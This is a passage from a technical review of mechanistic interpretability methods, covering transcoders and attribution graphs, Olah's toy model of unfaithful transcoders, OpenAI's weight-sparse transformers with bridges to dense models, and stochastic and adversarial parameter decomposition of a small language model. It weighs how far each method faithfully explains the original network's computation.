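where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ should be close to the MLP's real output $\mathbf{y}$. Researchers call each unit a feature, and $\mathbf{a}$ lists how active each one is, with most entries at zero. One row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate a feature, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what the feature adds to the output. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

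Earlier work mostly used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a set of activations from a few features and so describe what a network represents at one point. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a step in the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

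### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole language models at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

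This simplifies the resulting diagrams, because one feature can do what might otherwise take a near-copy in each layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term is the imitation error. The second is a penalty on active features. Its tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

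The full replacement model uses the features in place of all the MLPs at once and keeps the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by using only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but in the replacement model receives activations altered by its own earlier errors.

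### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time on such prompts is a poor guide to it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study. They run the original on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} + (\mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}) = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}$$

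They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each of the others) and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from that run. The local model then has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would also produce it, with the error terms supplying everything. The transcoder's quality depends on how much of the answer passes through the features rather than through the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

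With attention and normalisation fixed, the features affect each other in a simple way. A feature $s$ contributes its activation times a fixed weight to a later feature $t$, and the contributions add up to the input of $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{input of } t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential features. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group the features by hand.

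In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, and from there to features for saying "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method doesn't explain because it fixes the attention patterns in advance.

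Each graph also describes only one prompt. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle one could read general rules directly from them. But many of these weights link unrelated features, and they are often harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did read general rules for adding small numbers from the weights.

### Why another study reports 97%

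In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement, though the set-ups differ in several ways. They used transcoders for the open Qwen-3 models to trace how AI agents store facts about a user, update them and use them to answer questions.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 18-layer test model | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
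| Transcoder | Cross-layer, up to 10 million features | One per layer, 163,840 features each |
| Prompts | Varied text, uncertain next tokens only | 50 for each of three fixed templates |
| Same top prediction | 50% | 97.3% to 98.7% |

On 150 prompts per model, these percentages amount to two to four mismatches. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. One template, for example, ends where the model has to choose between "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". Mao and colleagues don't specify whether they fixed the attention patterns during this test, but doing so would also have made agreement easier. The type of transcoder is unlikely to be the reason, because Ameisen and colleagues got better agreement from cross-layer transcoders than from separate ones. The number of features is also unlikely to be the reason, since 163,840 in each of 28 to 40 layers comes to between 4.6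 and 6.6 million.

High agreement doesn't guarantee an informative graph either. The replacement for the smallest Qwen model matched it on 98.7% of prompts. But Mao and colleagues found that switching off the ten features that appeared most often in its graphs for extracting facts changed the probability of the predicted token about as little as switching off random features.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

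Šekrst and Geld, who criticised natural language autoencoders, give an example of a better-tested explanation from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the attribution graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer.

The graph suggests that the model worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But the model might have memorised the answer to the whole question, with Texas coming to mind as a by-product. To find out, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place. With an ordinary transcoder, a swap like this changes the original MLP's output to

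$$\mathbf{y} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{y} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{a})$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the list of features after the swap. The original model then continues from the altered activations. It answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from the question to "Austin" would not produce the capital of California. The test is like inserting the carry from one sum into another, except that researchers get the intermediate variable from a transcoder instead of choosing it in advance.

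### What matching outputs can't establish

Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology. In both cases, researchers study a manageable substitute and assume that their findings carry over to the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the only evidence for the substitute is that its outputs match the original's, its readable parts may not correspond to anything in the original.

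This is right about the agreement figures, although having to match every MLP's output leaves fewer alternatives. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge more than an ordinary one because its early features can directly supply the results of later layers. This happened in the toy circuit where several steps became a sum of single steps.

Experiments like the one with Dallas offer a partial answer, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, because Claude produced "Sacramento", not its replacement. A replacement that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such interventions generally matched their graphs across prompts, with some deviations. The answer is only partial because the features still belong to the transcoder. An intervention can show that a direction in Claude's activations affects the answer as a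 representation of Texas would, but that direction may not be a separate part of Claude's computation. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort, while people use the model billions of times a day.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a small case in which a transcoder matches a layer's outputs for the wrong reason. He presents the results as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two neurons per number:

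$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Most of the inputs are lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, with some entries set to zero. A transcoder trained on these finds the same two features per number as the original. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one list $\mathbf{p}$, which starts with three 1s and continues with zeros. The transcoder now acquired an extra feature,

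$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

which recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The original has nothing like it. Its answer for $\mathbf{p}$ takes three active neurons, one for each 1, but the transcoder can get the same answer with one active feature, and its training rewards it for using few. Olah found that how strongly the transcoder memorises depends on the product of how often the list repeats and how heavily training penalises active features.

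A simplified version with invented numbers makes the difference visible. Consider only the first three entries, and let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The memorising feature is then $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 for (1, 1, 1). The ordinary features have changed so that they stay silent on that list, for instance

$$\text{ReLU}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3\big)$$

for the first entry and likewise for the others. This transcoder is right on (1, 1, 1) and on (1, 0, 0). For (1, 1, 0), however, it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If lists with exactly two large entries are rare in training, the mistake costs little and the transcoder keeps it. An auditor would get a readable feature for a list the original never memorised, and wrong predictions for unusual inputs.

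### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the original layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of these responses, with the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For the simplified example at (1, 1, 1), the tables are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

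The transcoder has the same outputs as the original at this point but different derivatives. In the original, raising the first number raises only the first output. In the transcoder it raises all three, because they all come from the memorising feature.

Olah adds the squared difference between the tables, $\|J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$, to the training loss. In the example it is 6, one for each of the six wrong entries. Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so he estimates the squared difference from random directions $\mathbf{v}$, since $\mathbb{E}\,\|J_{\text{original}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\|^2$ is proportional to it. In the toy problem, the added term removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the first three entries remained slightly distorted.

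The remedy has weaknesses. A transcoder can get around the penalty by using features with large weights that are barely active, because these change the derivatives but add little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the derivatives exactly may also be undesirable in real networks. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the derivatives include small effects from those other uses, which a readable account should leave out. Olah did not try the method on a language model in this note.

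### Features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made the same comparison on 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It found that many features are close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. Such a feature reads from the activations and writes to the output in nearly the same directions as its neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both.

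These neuron features are a minority in most of the transcoders, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. In the late layers of Gemma models, they made up 5.9% of the features for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest, and accounted for between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

Neuron features also account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness, matching the derivatives of the original MLP much better than other features did. In late layers, zeroing all but the most active neurons matched the derivatives at least as well as a full transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from these neurons, keeping about 50 at a time. After they trained one linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs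 were further off. Transcoders evidently reproduce some details that don't affect the model's predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders find in the MLP. In one test, they trained transcoders repeatedly from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. In the smallest transcoders, 78% of the recurring features were neuron features. But the share fell as the transcoders grew, to 48% in those with about a million features, so roughly half of the recurring features in these larger transcoders did not match any single neuron.

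Transcoders still have an advantage with narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most. That text contained the phrase 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Neurons also become harder to interpret at lower activations, where they respond to more varied things. In late layers, though, a researcher studying the original network could often start with its own neurons instead of using a transcoder.

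### Transformers with few connections

Superposition makes ordinary networks hard to read, and transcoders try to undo it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to discourage it during training. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and allowed only a fixed number of nonzero weights. After every training step, the program keeps the $k$ largest entries of each weight matrix $W$ and sets the others to zero:

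$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training starts with all the weights available and lowers $k$ gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training also limits nonzero activations, but much less strictly, to about 1 in 4. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so each neuron tends to have a narrower role.

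To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The search learned which parts of the model to switch off, which meant fixing them at their average activation. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, because performance on the task collapsed when the team switched off only the few parts in a circuit and left the rest of the network running.

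One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines which mark the model outputs. The circuit is the trained model itself with the irrelevant parts removed, rather than an imitation of it.

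### Predicting a failure from the circuit

The circuit for closing lists shows what an auditor could gain. Python code closes a list inside another list with two brackets and a simple list with one. The model marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the preceding tokens, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

This works only if the text is about the usual length. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, so the model outputs one closing bracket. Two opening brackets give 0.2, so it outputs two. But in a text of 20 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.1, so we would expect the model to mistake the nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model when they made nested lists very long. They could also cause the opposite error by adding a comment with unmatched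 opening brackets before a simple list.

Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on the long lists. This suggests that they use a similar average, but other methods of counting might also fail on long lists. For the sparse model, the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs the researchers had not yet tried, which agreement on a fixed set of test cases could not have done.

These were favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand. Each took a researcher about a day. Some of the parts also do other jobs. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add more than 1,200. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit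 without knowing the task in advance.

### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Some of the extra computation is avoidable, since many neurons currently end up unused, but most of it probably isn't, because computer chips multiply full matrices much faster than matrices with scattered nonzero weights.

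A sparse model could in principle replace an ordinary one, as Rudin recommends for decisions about people. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, because they need so much more compute. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to learn from them which kinds of circuit to look for in other models.

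### Bridges to an ordinary model

An ordinary (dense) model may not close strings the way a sparse model does. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to train a sparse model to match an existing dense model's computation layer by layer. They placed a bridge between the two models before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts the sparse activations $h_i^{\text{s}}$ back. Both are linear, except that the encoder also sets its smaller outputs to zero.

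Besides ordinary training on code, the sparse model and the bridges have to meet two requirements. The converted activations must be close to the real ones, and the models must be able to take over from each other partway through. If $S_i$ is the rest of the sparse model from point $i$ to the output, $D_i$ the rest of the dense model, and $y$ the dense model's prediction, the loss for the second requirement is

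$$\sum_i \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(y \,\|\, D_i(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big)\Big]$$

The first half starts a computation in the dense model and finishes it in the sparse one, and the second half does the reverse. This is stricter than matching outputs, because the sparse model has to continue correctly from the dense model's intermediate results at every stage. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the two models. With four layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, there are $2^8 = 256$ mixtures, and Gao and colleagues trained only on those that switch once.

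They report two experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they took the sparse model's circuit for closing strings and chose a channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and changed its activations by

$$\alpha\,(c_{\text{single}} - c_{\text{double}})\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $c$ is the channel's activation for each kind of mark, $\mathbf{r}$ is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, and $\alpha$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

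In the second experiment, the dense model had to put a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel, from a second bridged sparse model, tracks whether the line began with a word that calls for a colon. Moving the dense model's activations towards `while True` made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe this as partly editing the dense model's representation.

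As with Dallas, the effect appeared in the original network, so the sparse channels correspond to something the dense model uses. The bridge is also too simple to perform the computation itself, unlike the flexible maps that can fit an algorithm to a random network. But each experiment changed one hand-picked channel and measured one output. Neither tested whether the dense model finds the opening mark and copies its type the way the sparse circuit does. Two models can share a representation of quotation marks but compute or use it differently.

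Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a four-layer model is much smaller than the systems an auditor would want to inspect. Using bridges to explain everything a leading model does would be too expensive, so they suggest training a sparse model on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would be cheaper, but the auditor would have to know in advance which texts bring out the behaviour.

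## The network's own weights, split into components

A transcoder has weights of its own, which may not correspond to anything in the original network. Parameter decomposition keeps the original's weights and rewrites them as a sum of simpler parts:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Together, the components make up the original network. Ideally, each component does one recognisable job, and the network uses only a few of them for any input.

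Countless sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method needs a way to choose among them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) chose by description length, on the principle that the shortest description of the data is best. Describing a network neuron by neuron is accurate, they note, but longer than necessary. They looked for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one input. For example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue may involve many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single component could contain all of it, and that removing this component should make no difference to inputs that don't use the fact.

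### From whole copies to rank-one parts

An attribution-based method published in January 2025 split a network's weights into parts that were each as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the memory. For each input, it used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the original network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but only within a narrow range of settings. The gradient estimates were often poor, and researchers had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

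Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the memory cost that June by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

A rank-one part computes a weighted sum of its input, with weights $\mathbf{v}$, and outputs that number times a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}$. For example, let $\mathbf{v} = (1, -1)$ and $\mathbf{u} = (3, 0)$. On the input (5, 2), the part computes 5 − 2 = 3 and outputs (9, 0). On (4, 4), it computes 0 and outputs (0, 0), so we could delete it without changing the result for that input. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

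The stochastic method also replaced the gradient estimates with small networks trained to predict how far each part can be removed on a given input. It tests these predictions by removing random amounts. It still worked only on toy networks, including some where the earlier method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended it to small transformers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues went on to decompose a small but complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD already referred to the attribution-based method. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

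### Four requirements and five loss terms

VPD relies on a causal importance function, a transformer that reads the original network's activations and gives each part a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. If $g = 1$, the part has to stay. If $g = 0$, we should be able to remove all or some of it without changing the output. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

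With $g = 0.3$, for instance, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1. The loss has five terms, which serve four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights | $L_\Delta$ |
| Minimality | Each input needs few parts | $L_{\text{importance}}$ |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Any combination of unneeded parts can go | $L_{\text{stochastic}}$, $L_{\text{adversarial}}$ |
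| Simplicity | Each part does as little as possible | $L_{\text{frequency}}$ |

$L_\Delta$ is the squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its parts. VPD keeps any remaining difference as an extra part, which makes the sum exact, and always counts that part as unneeded.

$L_{\text{importance}}$ sums $g^p$ over all the parts at each token. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the term closer to a count of the needed parts.

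Having rank one already keeps the parts fairly simple, but one part can still do two unrelated jobs. If both jobs write in the same direction, they merge into a single rank-one matrix:

$$\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_1^\top + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}_2^\top = \mathbf{u}(\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2)^\top$$

Merging parts never increases the number needed, so $L_{\text{importance}}$ doesn't discourage it. $L_{\text{frequency}}$ does, by adding a penalty of roughly $s\log_2(1+s)$ for each part, where $s$ is the number of tokens in a batch that need it. The penalty is about 4,609 for one part needed at 512 tokens, but about 4,099 in total for two parts needed at 256 tokens each, so splitting the part lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term partly because they had seen signs that some parts combined two functions.

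The remaining two terms measure how much the output changes when VPD replaces the weights with their masked versions. $L_{\text{stochastic}}$ uses a random $r$ for each part, and $L_{\text{adversarial}}$ uses a search for the values of $r$ that change the output most.

### Why every combination must be removable

Take a single weight of 1 and write it as the sum of three parts:

$$1 = (+5) + (-5) + (+1)$$

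Suppose the causal importance function marks the +5 and the −5 as unneeded on some input. Removing both leaves 1, so the output doesn't change, and these labels would pass a test that only removes all the unneeded parts together. But removing only the +5 leaves −4. The network gives the right output only because the two large parts cancel, so a description that mentions neither is misleading. Under VPD's stricter rule, both parts count as needed. This raises the training loss, which pushes training toward a different decomposition.

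A decomposition can also pass the weaker test by memorising. Suppose the network uses a weight of 1 in the same way for photos of cats and dogs, and a decomposition splits it into a cat part of +1, a dog part of +1 and a third part of −1 that no photo needs. The parts add up to 1, and each photo needs only one of them, but the network has no separate weights for cats and dogs. Removing only the −1 part gives a weight of 2, which shows that the split is artificial. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, a decomposition with a made-up part for every training example, which amounts to a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works.

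If any combination of the parts an input doesn't need can be removed, explanations of different inputs can also be combined. A network that keeps only the parts needed for cats and the parts needed for dogs should still give the right answer on both.

Nobody can test every combination, and random masks miss some failures. If a weight has 200 unneeded parts, 100 of +0.05 and 100 of −0.05, the errors from random masks mostly cancel, and the weight is typically off by about 0.2. Removing all the negative parts and keeping the positive ones shifts it by 5. VPD's adversary finds such combinations by gradient ascent, changing the masks step by step in whichever direction increases the error.

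However, we can require too much robustness. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise, and the positive and negative noise mostly cancels. Our 200 small parts might be this kind of noise, in which case a good decomposition would fail the adversary's test. When evaluating VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise on a single text, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

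### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The original network is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 28 million weights in its attention and MLP layers and left out the table that converts between tokens and activations. They allowed up to 38,912 components. The decomposition ended up using about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token.

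To see how much of the network's ability the components retain, they measured the loss on new text under various masks. They also reported the pretraining compute recovered, which is how far through training the original network was when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
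| Only parts with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with $g$ above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part multiplied by its $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to training with nearly a fifth less compute, because a network improves very slowly late in training. The row with $g$ above 0 matters most for extraction, since it keeps only the roughly 205 parts that are supposed to explain each prediction. With those alone, the network is about as good as it was an eighth of the way through its training. A loss of 2.71 means the network gives the correct token a probability of about 6.7% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 2.94 means about 5.3%.

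Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved that row by training on it directly, but they chose not to because a decomposition can score well there by cheating, as the one with cats and dogs does. For comparison, they cite a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 is much larger and was trained very differently.

The decomposition holds up against a short adversarial search but not against a longer one:

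| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary has found a way to remove supposedly unneeded parts that leaves the network far worse than guessing uniformly. Some of this divergence may be harmless noise of the kind described above, but nobody has shown that it is. For now, the requirement that rules out cancelling weights holds only against a fairly weak search.

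The adversary also makes a large difference to explanations of individual predictions. After the text `< u , v`, the original network predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of only 14 parts that could make this prediction with everything else removed at once, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. A search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 162 parts for the same prediction after `< u`.

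VPD also works on attention layers, whereas circuit tracing takes the attention patterns as given. In one layer, a pair of parts makes several attention heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. The behaviour is spread across heads, so a researcher who studied them one by one could have missed what they share.

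### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same network and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did, and this held for three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD on the network's final output, which the test measures, whereas they had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations.

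They therefore trained more transcoders on the final output. During training, each transcoder can receive either the original network's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for ordinary one-layer transcoders.

| Test | Best transcoders trained this way | Transcoders trained the other way | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
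| Clean inputs | 0.18 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

(Oddly, VPD does worse here than in the earlier table, where masking the attention layers as well raised the loss by only 0.23.)

So VPD loses its lead when all the methods are trained on the same objective, but it does about equally well in both tests. Transcoders do very badly in the test they weren't trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that those transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. That seems right, since a faithful imitation of an MLP should work with either kind of input. VPD's stability is weaker evidence that it is faithful, because training with random and adversarial masks had already exposed it to many kinds of disturbance.

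Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into several narrow ones when they have room for more. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many components, the number in use hardly changed, whereas in the transcoders the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

### Editing the network by hand

If a part does only one job, changing it should affect only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part from the third layer that becomes active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in `:)`. They kept its reading direction $\mathbf{v}$ and replaced its writing direction $\mathbf{u}$ with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The change should not affect colons in ordinary text, because the part is rarely active there.

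The hand edit worked but had some side effects. For comparison, they trained LoRA corrections to do the same thing, on examples they had found using the component. With 10 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The hand edit needed no training examples, which is useful when examples are scarce, and anyone can see what it changed. The edit doesn't show that an auditor could find and edit a part for something like deception, which may not have its own part.

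### The case for keeping the original's form

In VPD, every combination of parts is a possible set of weights for the original network. Many other proposals describe the network with a different kind of object, such as a tree, a text or a wider layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes the description hard to use. A transcoder can compute things that the original network's architecture can't, so a researcher who understands the transcoder still doesn't know which of the original weights to change, or what the original network will do with unfamiliar text. In a summary for general readers, Goodfire similarly compares activations to thoughts and argues that reading them doesn't explain the computation that produced them.

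The argument is sound within limits, but descriptions in another form have some use for both purposes. Swapping transcoder features for Texas and California made Claude answer "Sacramento", as the researchers had predicted. But the swap changed activations only during a single run, and a permanent change to the weights is harder to derive from a transcoder. The best evidence on unfamiliar text comes from OpenAI's sparse transformer, where researchers used the circuit for closing brackets to predict mistakes on long lists. That circuit consisted of the network's own weights, which supports Bushnaq and colleagues' view. Their experiments don't include a comparable test of VPD.

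VPD also depends on a second neural network, the causal importance function, to predict which parts each input needs. Going by its published dimensions, this function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the network it helps to explain. The parts themselves contain none of these weights, and researchers can check the function's predictions by removing parts and looking at the output. But an auditor who wants to know which parts a new input will need has to run a large network that nobody can read.

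### Which description should be short?

The original idea was to find the shortest description of the network's mechanisms, but one could describe several things. Each of the roughly 10,000 parts contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so together they contain between 15 and 38 million. The weights they came from contain 28 million numbers, so the decomposition might be longer than those weights when written out in full.

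Splitting the weights into parts shortens the description when we describe one prediction at a time. The 205 parts that a token needs contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, at most 3% as many as the weights. A reader who already has the full list of parts only needs to know which ones are in use. Identifying one part out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so identifying 205 takes about 2,700 bits.

Bushnaq and colleagues use both of these lengths when they group parts that tend to work together. The cost of a grouping into $k$ groups is

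$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, n_i\big)$$

where $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is in use and $n_i$ is the number of parts in it. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The choice of $\alpha$ decides which matters more. They say they didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that either length is the right one. They want a short description of the computation, and a list of weights leaves out how the parts' effects combine at a neuron. Suppose one part sends −1 to a neuron and another sends +2, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Together they produce 1, but calculating their effects separately and adding them would give 0 + 2 = 2. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly the parts influence each other, but they acknowledge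 that nobody could compute the network's output from such a graph alone. They also know of no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is.

Even so, this use of description length is safer for an auditor than Ruthenis's search for the shortest program, which would discard the waves in clock addition. Parameter decomposition has to keep the waves, because its components must add up to the network's weights, which produce them.

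### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

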